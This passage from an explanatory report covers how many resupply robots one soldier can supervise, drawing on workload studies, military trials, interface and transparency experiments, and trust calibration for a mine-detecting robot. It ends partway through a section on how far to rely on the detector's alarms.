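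Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit rather than a forecast. They cite studies in which people's performance dropped markedly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each resupply robot takes 20 per cent of the soldier's time, so three would take 60 per cent and a fourth would bring the total to 80. The 70 per cent threshold therefore also gives a limit of three, though the agreement is partly luck because the waiting time in the table is invented.

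To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and none had operated drones in the field. Each participant used one of four versions of a planning aid. The simplest was a table of times and targets. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

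The longest delays occurred when operators failed to notice a problem. These averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for dealing with the problem. Including the delays cut the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36 per cent with the most automated planning aid and by up to 67 per cent with the others. One version of the aid predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but participants using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft in trouble.

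Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these delays in seconds don't apply to a supply track. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more likely to apply there. It suggests that before adding another robot, a platoon should make sure that the soldier notices when one stops.

### What the formula leaves out

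Interaction time grows as robots are added, although the formula treats it as constant. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. Choosing and understanding take longer with more robots because the soldier has more to search through and remember. If supervising five robots adds 30 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls from 5 to 8/2.5 + 1 = 4.2.

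A mixture of machines is even harder to supervise because the soldier also has to remember what each one can do. Military Times reports that during Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, the US Army used autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and anti-drone tools on the same obstacle. Fan-out measured with identical robots is a poor guide to how many different machines one soldier could handle.

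Several robots may also need help at once, and this becomes more likely as the number of robots grows. If each needs help a fifth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need help at once about 10 per cent of the time with three robots and 26 per cent of the time with five.

On the track, the real figure would be higher because the robots' problems are linked. When the lead robot stops for a ration tin, the one behind it has to stop too. Rain makes the whole track slippery, and jamming can cut off every machine at once. The soldier's workload therefore peaks when the enemy is most active, so the platoon leader should choose only as many robots as the soldier can manage on a bad day.

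The soldier also has to spend time on his own safety. While he studies a picture of a suspected mine, he isn't watching the tree line, and he may have to move if a drone finds his post. If the platoon assigns a second soldier to guard him and a third to load the robots and change their batteries, it is using three soldiers for three robots. That can still be worthwhile, because three robots carry 600 kg, as much as 24 soldiers on foot. But the platoon leader has to account for all three soldiers when he decides who is left to hold the position.

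Finally, the formula treats all interruptions the same. A robot that stops safely every 5 minutes has a shorter neglect time than one that drives for 20 minutes and then runs over a mine, so a unit that chose its robots by fan-out alone would choose the second robot.

### Measuring the soldier's workload

A soldier may keep three robots moving and still be close to his limit, so researchers also measure how hard he is working. The most common method is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean more workload, so a high performance rating means the person thinks they did badly.

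In the original method, the person then compares all 15 pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average, so ratings of 80, 10, 70, 30, 60 and 50 give a score of 50.

In this example, the soldier's average score of 50 hides his mental demand rating of 80. A single rating after a one-hour run may also fail to show that he was overwhelmed for three minutes. No score marks the point at which people start to fail. The scale is most useful for comparing the same people doing the same job in two ways, such as supervising two robots and then three.

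Sensors can track workload during the task. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, used measurements such as heart rate, breathing, pupil size, voice and muscle activity from 64 people who supervised a simulated aircraft while walking between two workstations. Software predicted each person's overall workload one, two and four minutes ahead. Predictions four minutes ahead, based on four minutes of earlier data, had a correlation of 0.57 with the workload that the researchers' model assigned to the tasks, compared with 0.14 when workload was assumed to stay the same.

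Four minutes' warning would be enough for a robot to wait under trees before its supervisor became overloaded, which is a form of adaptive allocation. But the researchers compared the software's predictions with a model of how demanding the tasks should be, so the correlation doesn't show that the software can tell when a person is about to make mistakes. The workload also changed every seven and a half minutes, much more regularly than it would at the front.

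### Trials with crews and teams

Real crews can supervise far fewer robots than the formula predicts, as the US Army's experience with robotic combat vehicles shows. The Army hoped that one soldier would eventually control several vehicles. In a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers riding in modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled robots converted from old M113 personnel carriers. Each robot took two soldiers, one to drive and one to operate its sensors and weapon, a fan-out of one half.

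The Army cancelled the programme in 2025, before production, largely because the vehicles cost too much for something that a cheap drone could destroy. The Army therefore never learned whether better software would have reversed the ratio. It still wants robotic combat vehicles and has newer evidence about their operators.

In an Army Research Laboratory study published on 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation in a two-week simulation against a human-controlled opposing force. According to Military Times, the formation included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of "launched effects", the Army's term for small drones and similar devices that a larger vehicle releases. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

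This is encouraging, because the fear was that each added machine would wear the crew down. But it doesn't show that one soldier can run many robots. If all 13 worked at once, the formation had about three soldiers for every large vehicle. With so few people, a small average rise in workload would also be hard to detect. If the missions became harder as the soldiers gained practice, that practice may have hidden the extra demand. The simulation also left out mud, broken tracks and the danger of being shot at. A separate study by the laboratory, on reconnaissance with autonomous vehicles, lists mental workload, trust, communications and shared understanding among the subjects that still need research.

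In *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, Stevenson (2025) describes a larger experiment on who in a team benefits when machines take over some of the work. The 240 participants formed 40 teams of six. Each team drove a simulated convoy of three cars, with a driver and a lookout in every car, and searched for assigned targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. To imitate the constant monitoring that soldiers do, the lookouts also watched a stream of shapes on a tablet and tapped when one matched a description.

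Every team made four 16-minute drives in random order: one without help, one in which the cars drove themselves, one in which software alerted the lead lookout to targets, and one with both kinds of help. After each drive, participants filled in a modified version of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire that kept four of the original scales but replaced frustration and performance with the demands of controlling one's emotions and monitoring one's own performance. A second questionnaire covered the demands of teamwork, such as coordinating with the others.

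When the cars drove themselves, the drivers' average rating for mental demand fell from 52 to 46 and for effort from 50 to 39. The lookouts' rating for mental demand stayed at about 64 in every drive. The drivers' overall workload was about 16 points below the lookouts' when the cars drove themselves, although the two groups had not differed significantly without help.

The target-detection software didn't reduce the lookouts' workload either. Only one lookout in three received its alerts, and that person had to confirm each target on an extra tablet whether or not the software was running. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what a better detection aid could do.

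The designers expected drivers to use their freed attention to help with the search, but the drivers' ratings for monitoring their own performance fell from 58 to 39 and those for coordinating with the team fell from 60 to 45. Stevenson suggests that the drivers became less involved in the search, which matters for any plan to give a soldier more robots because he has time to spare. The lookouts' workload ratings hardly changed, so they show that the lookouts got no relief but don't support Stevenson's conclusion that automation shifts work onto them.

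The 240 participants drove along a straight road with no threats, and only three of them had served in the armed forces. The study also reports how hard people felt they were working, not how many targets they found. A platoon could still check for the same imbalance by asking everyone on a run to rate their workload, including the drone operator and the guard. The soldier with the robots may be comfortable while the guard watches the sky and the tree line alone.

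### From operating robots to commanding them

In an analysis that Military Times describes, retired Army leaders Rowland and Hester argue that the Army has to change what soldiers do with robots as well as how many robots they have. They expect soldiers to move from operating one machine to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and finally to commanding autonomous formations through mission command, in which subordinates choose how to meet the commander's intent.

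A soldier who helps each robot for 2 minutes in every 10 can supervise only a few. If he could instead give a robot the commander's intent in 2 minutes and leave it alone for two hours, the formula would give a fan-out of 61. The number of robots would then depend more on roads, batteries and enemy drones than on his attention.

For one soldier to supervise several robots, the robots would need a long neglect time when things go wrong as well as when they go right. A robot that drives alone for two hours on a quiet track but calls for help whenever it meets jamming, a crater or an empty village would leave its commander as busy as before when he has least time. The robots would also have to recognise when their orders no longer served their purpose. If the radio link was down and a robot found the platoon's position abandoned, it would have to choose between searching for the platoon, hiding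 and going home. The right choice would depend on whether the platoon was under attack or had moved 300 m to better cover.

Soldiers can state their intent briefly to each other because they share years of training. A sergeant ordered to "get them ammunition before dark" understands many unstated limits, including that he shouldn't drive through a family to do it. A robot needs someone to supply those limits, as the logical robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example does, and if a soldier has to write them out for every mission, stating intent no longer saves attention. Plays written in advance would save that effort, but only in situations that someone had foreseen.

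Commanders would also need a way to judge what a robot can do. A leader who has seen a corporal handle a hard task can usually trust him with an easier one of the same kind, but trained software is less consistent. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an opinion piece in favour of commanding software by intent, cites tests by the research organisation METR. In all six attempts, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

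Since 2023 the writer has run dozens of software agents at home under a mission-command approach to buy underpriced computer hardware. That experience is some evidence that software can pursue a goal without step-by-step orders. However, the agents don't have to move over difficult ground, and their mistakes lose money, whereas a robot's bad decision in the field can kill someone. The article recommends qualifying agents on real missions and judging them by what they do when cut off from their commander. It also argues that the commander has to accept all the risk, since giving software an order doesn't make it accountable. A platoon leader with 61 robots would then be responsible for all of them, even though he could not possibly watch them all.

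Rowland and Hester want brigades to start training with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases before the machines are perfect, so that soldiers find the failures and adjust their tactics before they reach the Army's main combat training centres. Such training could also measure how fan-out changes under pressure. A unit could have one soldier supervise three robots on a clear day, then jam the link, move the receiving platoon without updating the robots, and send the soldier to a new post halfway through. The number of robots still delivering ammunition at the end would be a better guide for planning than the number the soldier managed before the disruptions.

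## Designing the interface

The interface is everything a soldier uses to direct a robot and find out what it is doing, including the hand controller, the map, the camera pictures and the alarms. It has a large effect on fan-out. If a better screen cut the resupply soldier's interaction time from 2 minutes to 1, his fan-out would rise from 5 to 9 under the simple formula, with no change to the robots.

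### The hand controller

Soldiers may not be the best judges of which controller suits them. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) compares eight controllers tested at a US Army weapons laboratory. The participants were 20 active-duty soldiers, nearly all infantrymen, with an average age of 24 and about four years' service. They used seven of the controllers to steer a robotic combat vehicle through an obstacle course, and five to fire at 20 stationary targets that appeared one at a time at different distances.

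The soldiers did best overall with a controller that Cheng identifies only as C3. They finished the course faster with it than with C4, and had fewer collisions than with C1 or C4. In gunnery, they hit all the targets sooner with C3 than with C8, though they fired about as many rounds with every controller. However, they preferred C8 for gunnery, so choosing a controller by their preference alone would have meant choosing the slower one.

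The controllers appear only as codes, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between thumbsticks, a joystick or something else. Cheng points out that soldiers of different ages grew up with different video game controllers, so an older group might have done better with another one. The soldiers also shot at stationary targets, and Cheng wants follow-up tests that include fatigue, conflicting sensations and more realistic targets.

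The soldier on the resupply run would need another kind of test, because he uses the controls only when a robot gets stuck, perhaps 40 minutes after he last drove one. In a fair trial, he would try each controller without practising first, wearing gloves, with a loaded robot already tilted in a ditch.

### Ways of giving orders

Steering a robot by hand takes more attention than any other way of directing it. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels at which a person can hand over a task. He can order single actions, such as "go left". He can name a procedure he shares with the robot, such as a search pattern, which is how plays work. Or he can set a goal and let the robot choose how to reach it. Each higher level takes less of his attention but makes the robot more likely to do something he didn't expect.

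Waypoints, the points on a map that a robot drives through in order, are the usual way to set a route. They are silent and precise, and they leave a record of what the soldier ordered. But the soldier has to look at the screen to place them, and a waypoint 5 m off may put the robot in a ditch.

Hand signals suit soldiers who can see the robot, because they are silent and infantry already use them. The soldier at the near end of the track can't use them, because the robots are soon kilometres away, but the platoon could wave a robot into cover when it arrives. The designer has to decide whose signals the robot should obey, since a villager or an enemy can also raise a hand.

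Speech leaves the soldier's hands and eyes free. A short list of fixed commands, such as "halt" and "back up", is easier for software to recognise than free speech and easier for a frightened person to remember. But gunfire and wind can drown out speech, and a voice can give away a hidden position. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, note that many current interfaces accept only one kind of input, usually touch, and that combining several kinds makes communication more robust. At the least, "halt" should work by voice and by a physical button.

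The newest option is to give orders in ordinary language. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army Research Laboratory showed such systems at an event in Maryland on 27 August 2026. Soldiers could direct teams of air and ground robots this way, and the software was meant to interpret the operator's intent. The robots shared what they found through semantic maps, which label places and objects with words such as "wall" or "lane". A robot needs such a map to act on "wait behind the wall by the well", because coordinates alone don't identify walls or wells.

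The laboratory wants these tools to reduce soldiers' workload and to work where communications fail. The report gives no figures for how often the robots misunderstood an order, and the research it describes still has to pass to other partners before soldiers can use it. The tests described earlier, in which robot arms received reworded instructions, are a reason for caution.

As a simple safeguard, the robot can draw its interpretation of an order on the map before it moves. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype interface called FLEX-IT, in which a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. A soldier who says "take the lane" and sees the dashed line run through a ploughed field can catch the mistake before the robot gets stuck there.

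### What the robot should show

Transparency is the extent to which the interface shows what the robot is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. These three parts come from a model that Chen and colleagues developed at the Army Research Laboratory, based on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives their surroundings, then understands what they mean, then predicts what will happen next. The table applies the model to a moment when the lead robot finds the track blocked.

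| Level | What the soldier learns | On the resupply run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's state, goal and proposed action | Robot 1 has stopped and proposes the lane behind the houses |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it took into account | A fallen tree blocks the track, and the field is too soft for the load |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Arrival ten minutes later; nobody has searched the lane for mines |

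In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and a soldier in a hurry may need only some of them. If an enemy drone is circling the halted robot, he can decide from the proposed action and the expected result alone.

Chen and colleagues also stress that transparency isn't meant to raise trust. If a display shows that a robot often mistakes grass for solid obstacles, the operator should trust the robot less on overgrown ground. Every added item takes time to read, so they expected transparency to increase workload unless the interface processed some of the information for the operator, for example by calculating the arrival time.

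### The Squad Member and IMPACT experiments

Researchers tested the model in two US defence projects. The Autonomous Squad Member was a small ground robot that would travel with an infantry squad. IMPACT was planning software for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes the four displays used in a 2016 Squad Member experiment. The first showed basic information, such as the robot's status, camera picture and map position. The second added an icon showing the reason for the robot's action. The third also showed predicted resource use as one to three red blocks. The fourth also made a block half-transparent where the prediction was uncertain.

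In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 people monitor the robot through four such displays while looking for threats in a virtual environment. With the fuller displays, participants knew more about what the robot was doing and trusted it more, and their workload did not differ. In the 2016 experiment, however, according to Bhaskara, reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness but the display that added uncertainty did not.

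Both of these experiments tested what people knew and felt about the robot. The work on planning software also tested their decisions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that proposed a first and a second plan for every mission. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of factors such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants therefore had to know when to reject advice that looked good, much as the scout did when he departed from the standing rule.

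Participants made better decisions and trusted the software more when it showed them more information. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload. Most of the gain came from showing the reasons for the software's plan. According to Bhaskara, participants correctly accepted the plan 87 per cent of the time when they saw these reasons, 11 points more than when they saw only the plan. Showing the software's uncertainties as well raised the figure to only 89 per cent.

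Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar comparison in which participants defended a base. Participants again performed better when they saw reasons and uncertainties, and their trust matched the software's quality more closely, but this time they responded more slowly. The delay is minor when a soldier is planning a patrol, but it could matter when the soldier's robot is halted in the open.

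More information sometimes made operators perform worse. Bhaskara cites two route-selection experiments in which performance fell at the highest level of transparency. In one, participants guiding a convoy saw a recommendation to change route, then the reason (such as dense fog), and finally how old the fog report was. The researchers thought the age created ambiguity, because participants couldn't tell from the display whether an hour-old report of fog still held. Bhaskara concluded that the first five studies did not settle how much operators should see.

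Nearly all this work assumed that the robot made no mistakes. The third and last Squad Member study, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), dropped that assumption. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. The robot sometimes misread events, while the soldiers always responded to them correctly. The robot always gave the result it expected and a reason for its action, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

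A mistake by the robot lowered people's trust in it whether or not they had seen its logic. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants kept rating its reliability lower even after it stopped making errors. The ratings recovered slowly, but people who had seen an error stayed less sure of their own ratings for the rest of the experiment. The fuller explanation raised trust only while the robot was gathering or filtering information. Neither the robot's errors nor its explanations affected participants' workload, situation awareness or success in spotting targets.

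People reasonably lose some trust in a robot that has just made a mistake, and an explanation that prevented this would do harm, so the finding doesn't show that explanations fail. The participants were also only watching, so the study did not test whether the fuller explanation would have helped someone catch the error in time.

Explanations seem to help when a robot does something surprising that isn't an error. Kox and colleagues put 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust fell when the robot gave no reason but held steady when it explained the change, and the explanation didn't add to people's workload. Trust also depended on whether the mission then ended better or worse than planned, and this effect was the same with or without an explanation.

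### Reasons and confidence figures

More recent experiments support showing reasons and cast doubt on showing bare confidence figures. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that people used automated advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload when the system was more transparent. Information about the automation's confidence had no overall effect, although people relied on the advice less when confidence was low. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an aid to judge possible collisions. The aid displayed its confidence beside each recommendation, but the figures brought no benefit.

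Another option is to let each operator choose how much information the display shows. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a task that involved controlling uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency again improved accuracy, but people who could choose their own level did no better than those with a fixed one. A platoon can therefore train everyone on one good display, which is also simpler when soldiers swap jobs.

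Chen and colleagues had already reviewed ways of displaying uncertainty, and thought the evidence was far from clear. They suggested replacing single probabilities, which people easily misread, with ranges or graphics. In one experiment they describe, colours marked each source of information as reliable, partly reliable or degraded, based on factors such as its age and the weather. When they were busy, people with this aid coped better than people without it.

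For mine detection, the second level, the reasons, is the hard part. The planning software in the IMPACT work compared speeds, fuel and sensor coverage, so it could display that comparison as its reason. A mine detector produces only a score, and a designer who wrote "curved metal edge" beside it would be inventing a reason that the detector may not have used. It is more honest to show the picture with the suspicious patch outlined and add facts that other parts of the system can check, such as whether the picture is unlike the training pictures.

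### Calling for attention

Chen and colleagues distinguish two habits a soldier may form with an alarm, acting when it sounds and taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms weaken the first habit and are the most likely reason for people to stop using a machine that is usually right. Missed mines should weaken the second, but a soldier seldom learns about a mine his robot rolled past.

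A threshold low enough to catch the mine under the leaves would also flag 40 harmless objects, and by the thirtieth false alarm the soldier would be clicking "continue" after only a glance.

The designer can avoid this trade-off by giving different scores different signals. When the robot slows down for a score between 0.3 and 0.7, the picture appears at the side of the screen without a sound. At 0.7 or above, the robot stops and the tone sounds. The tone also sounds when a robot stops for any other reason, because in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated aircraft, unnoticed problems caused much longer delays than queues did. A robot that is driving normally triggers no sound.

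The soldier has more time to answer if the robot slows down. If the camera detects a patch 10 m ahead and the robot has to halt 4 m short of it, the soldier has 6 m of driving in which to decide. That takes less than 4 seconds at 6 km/h and about 11 seconds at 2 km/h. If he answers each of the 40 pictures in time, slowing down adds about five minutes to the run, compared with two hours for full stops. If he doesn't answer in time, the robot halts. His answer should also apply to the second robot, so that he doesn't have to judge the same stone twice.

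A soldier may miss an alarm while watching the tree line with shells landing nearby. A vibrating wristband is quieter than a tone and harder to miss than a flashing icon.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tracked pilots' eyes and heads during real air combat manoeuvres. The pilots carried out other combat tasks while software appeared to be flying the aircraft. Performance and trust rose and workload fell when a system helped pilots divide their attention between the autopilot and their other tasks.

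A system that tracks the user's eyes and directs their gaze with cues suits a cockpit, because the pilot sits still among fixed instruments. Tracking the eyes of a soldier crouching in a ditch would be harder, and a cue that drew his gaze to the screen could draw it away from an approaching drone. The system would need information about threats outside the screen, which in a small unit usually only people have.

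### Displays that respond to trust

Some researchers want the display to change with the operator's trust, showing more information when he trusts the machine too much or too little. A first step is to measure trust while he works. Scielzo and Lin put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator and had them direct four uncrewed aircraft through a tablet. Their mission was to destroy air-defence sites and ignore decoys.

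The software gave each suspected site a confidence score, and participants were to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the scores were misleading. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the scale blinked if they hadn't used it for 45 seconds.

Average trust was 3.8 in missions where the scores were right from the start and 2.4 in missions where they began wrong. Later changes made little difference. When the first three scores in a mission were right and the last two wrong, trust was not significantly lower than when all five were right. This is a good reason to use an adaptive display, since someone who has stopped updating their opinion may need a reminder to do so. Scielzo and Lin did not build one for this study. Their employer, the military training company CAE USA, paid for the research.

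A deeper difficulty is that the software can't tell whether a soldier trusts a robot too much unless it has an accurate estimate of how reliable the robot is at that moment. It might have one on a dry track that resembles the test ground, but on wet leaves that no engineer tested, the estimate would be wrong, and the software might reassure the soldier just when he was right to worry.

Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the live ratings had no significant link with how well participants identified targets, though a longer questionnaire after each mission did. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes only weak links between people's trust and whether they followed the advice. It would be safer for the display to respond to what the soldier does. If he approves ten pictures in a row in under a second each, for example, it could enlarge the next picture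 and ask him to mark the object before he continues.

### Funerals for robots

Soldiers grow attached to robots that nobody designed to be likeable. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?* describes a funeral at Camp Taji in Iraq for Boomer, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot weighing just over 30 pounds (about 14 kg). A roadside bomb had destroyed it after years of service. Soldiers and Marines gathered at a grave, a bugler played and a soldier fired a salute. The troops had awarded the robot a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart, which are medals meant for people.

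Other crews hated their machines. A Marine quoted in the same article remembered a robot that accelerated for no reason and steered erratically. Two or three times a week it drove into a ditch beside a suspected bomb, and the team had to call out bomb-disposal specialists. One day the Marines drove it over a pressure plate on purpose and enjoyed watching it blow up.

These accounts are anecdotal, but both crews treated a remote-controlled vehicle as a character, one loyal and the other obnoxious, seemingly depending on how reliable it was. In the last Squad Member study, participants likewise found the robot less likeable, intelligent and lifelike when it made errors.

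Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, uses a theory from psychology to explain why soldiers interpret a machine's behaviour in human terms. People understand other people better than they understand machines, so they apply what they know about people. They do this more when they badly need to predict what the machine will do, and when they are lonely. All three conditions apply to a soldier who spends a night in a covered post with two robots on a screen.

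Attachment to a robot can change the risks people take. Researchers working with the US Air Force Academy gave some teams in a simulation a robot with a personality and others a plain one. Teams with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it in danger of destruction (University of South Australia, 2019). They did about as well overall, because they worked harder and were willing to take more risks themselves. Those risks were harmless in a simulation, but in the field a soldier might run into the open to drag a robot out of a ditch, although armies use robots to keep soldiers out of such danger.

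### Teammate or tool

Advocates of presenting robots as teammates argue that the relationship changes once a robot pursues goals by itself. Someone using a tool only has to know how to use it, whereas someone working beside a machine that chooses its own route has to know what it plans to do and when it will need him. Julia Wright, who led the last Squad Member study, told the Army's news service that the effort aimed to make "autonomous teammates rather than simply tools". The Air Force Academy researchers also hold that a robot has to be accepted as a teammate before it can fit fully into a unit. Johnson adds that human-like features can make people more willing to work with a machine and help them cope with too much information.

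The opposing case is that the word and the personality mislead soldiers. Someone who thinks of the robot as a comrade will expect it to notice what a comrade would, such as an empty village, and to understand why the ammunition has to arrive before dark. Johnson warns that popular accounts of human-like machines already give people false ideas of what such machines can do. He also worries that soldiers who treat machines as people may come to treat people as no better than machines, though he describes much of his discussion as speculative. Ladetto similarly objects that a team implies solidarity.

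There is a stronger case for presenting a supply robot as a tool, because much of its value lies in the unit's willingness to lose it. Designers can still copy how a good teammate communicates. The gains in the Squad Member and IMPACT experiments came from icons, maps and short texts about intentions and reasons, all of which a robot can display without a name or a face. For example, it can display "Possible mine, stopping in 6 m", which gives the soldier what he needs to know. "I'm worried about this patch" would suggest that the robot can worry and will also worry about the next patch.

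Soldiers will probably name their robots however the interface is designed. The platoon leader can limit the harm from this attachment by deciding before the run when to abandon a machine, for example whenever recovering it would require anyone to leave cover in daylight.

### The screen at 0.4

The screen below shows one way to apply the evidence, using illustrative figures. In this example, the lead robot's camera has picked up a curved edge under wet leaves four kilometres along the track, and the detector has scored it 0.4.

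```
ROBOT 1   slowing, will stop 4 m short of the patch
ROBOT 2   following, 100 m behind

[camera picture,            [drone picture,
 patch outlined]             taken before the rain]

POSSIBLE MINE
  Picture unlike those the detector was trained on
  On the practice lane, 6 of 50 patches
  with this score were mines

Drone can look again in 3 min.
Ammunition would still arrive 45 min before dark.

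[DRONE LOOK]    [GO AROUND]    [DRIVE OVER: hold 2 s]
```

The top lines show what the robots are doing, which is the first level of transparency. The pictures take up most of the real screen because the soldier is the second detector and may recognise the edge at once. The drone picture is labelled "taken before the rain" rather than "2 hours old" because the convoy experiment suggests that people given only an age have to guess what it means.

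The interface doesn't show the score. A soldier would wrongly read 0.4 as a 40 per cent chance of a mine, and experiments have found little benefit in showing confidence figures alone. The count from the practice lane is a better guide, as long as the unit did the counting on similar ground. Six in 50 is 12 per cent, well above the 5 per cent at which a stop became worthwhile in the earlier calculation. The line about the unfamiliar picture warns him that even this count may be wrong here.

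The sentence about the ammunition is there because people facing a sure loss tend to gamble to avoid it, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. If the screen said "drone look: 3 minutes lost", the soldier might take the risk and drive on. Telling him that the ammunition will still arrive before dark presents the same delay as part of a mission that succeeds.

The buttons make the cautious choices quick to select and the dangerous one slow. Going around is safe only if the ground beside the track has been searched, so the button for going around should stay grey until the drone has flown over that ground. If the soldier chooses nothing, the robot halts and the tone sounds. The patch then stays marked on both robots' maps.

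This screen doesn't show a patch that scores 0.2, so the map should never colour a stretch of track green or label it "clear". The label "Searched, nothing above 0.3" is longer but accurate.

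## When a soldier's trust in a robot is right

When a robot reports "Searched, nothing above 0.3", the soldier still has to decide whether to send an ambulance down that stretch of track. His decision depends partly on trust, his expectation that the robot will do its task in an uncertain and risky situation. Reliance is how he then acts, whether he uses the robot, checks it, overrides it or leaves it behind. His trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the current conditions, so a robot that often fails deserves little trust.

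### What trust should match

Most research on calibration goes back to Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argue that people rely on trust because machines are too complex, and situations too unpredictable, for anyone to understand a machine completely. The soldier on the resupply run can't read the detector's weights, so he has to act on trust.

A soldier who trusts a robot too much will use it where it doesn't work, which Lee and See call misuse. One who trusts it too little gives up help it could provide, which they call disuse. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, describes disuse by drivers who keep control although the car could drive more safely and efficiently.

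Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it follows changes in what the machine can do. If the mine detector finds far fewer mines under wet leaves and the soldier's trust hardly changes, that trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the soldier trusts one function at one time or the machine as a whole. On the same morning, a soldier may be right to trust a robot to follow the track but wrong to trust it to find mines.

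A soldier's trust in a robot may rest on what it has done so far, on how it works, or on what its designers built it to do. A record of 50 safe runs on dry ground is good evidence that another dry run will be safe, but poor evidence about a wet one. If he also knows that the detector needs to see the edge of a mine, he can work out that leaves will make mines harder to detect.

### Why trust and reliance part

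Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Suppose two soldiers think that the detector misses one mine in ten. One has an hour of daylight to spare and flies the drone along the track again. The other has a platoon that is out of ammunition, so he sends the robots on. Both may be right to act as they do, although they trust the detector equally.

Self-confidence also affects whether a soldier relies on a robot. In a 1994 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators tended to switch to manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation. A soldier who is confident in his driving may therefore take over even from a robot he considers good. A heavy workload can have the opposite effect, because a soldier under fire may accept whatever route the robot proposes. Checking the route also takes effort,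 and a soldier 4 km from the robot has to fly a drone there to do it.

Reliance also comes in degrees. Instead of simply using a robot or leaving it behind, a soldier can slow it down, ask it for more pictures or send the drone first. A platoon leader who sees a soldier use a robot all day can't conclude that the soldier trusts it, because the soldier may have had no better choice.

### What an alarm is worth

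To decide how far to rely on a detector, a soldier needs to know how often its alarms are right and how often its silence is wrong. Both differ from the detector's hit rate, though people easily confuse them with it.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the objects on the track are mines. On ground like that in its training pictures, the detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the mines and 10 per cent of the harmless objects. Suppose also that under wet leaves it finds only 60 per cent of the mines but raises the same number of false alarms. The table shows the results for 10,000 objects in each condition. These figures, and all the platoon's figures below, are illustrative.

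| | Familiar ground | Wet leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mines with an alarm | 180 | 120 |
| Mines without an alarm | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless objects with an alarm | 980 | 980 |
| Harmless objects without an alarm | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Chance that an alarm is a mine | 180 of 1,160, or 16% | 120 of 1,100, or 11% |
| Chance that a silent object is a mine | 20 of 8,840, or 1 in 442 | 80 of 8,900, or 1 in 111 |

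On familiar ground, the detector finds nine mines in ten, but five in six of its alarms are false. Harmless objects outnumber mines by 49 to 1, so even if the detector mistakes only a small share of them for mines, it gives many more false alarms than real ones.

When the robot raises no alarm at an object, it is four times as likely to have missed a mine under the leaves as on familiar ground, and the soldier has almost no way of noticing. In a run past 50 objects, he can expect 5.8 alarms on familiar ground and 5.5 under the leaves. The screen looks the same, and so does the share of alarms that turn out to be tins. But the chance that the lead robot drives over at least one mine it failed to detect rises from about one run in ten to one in three.

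### How far to rely on it

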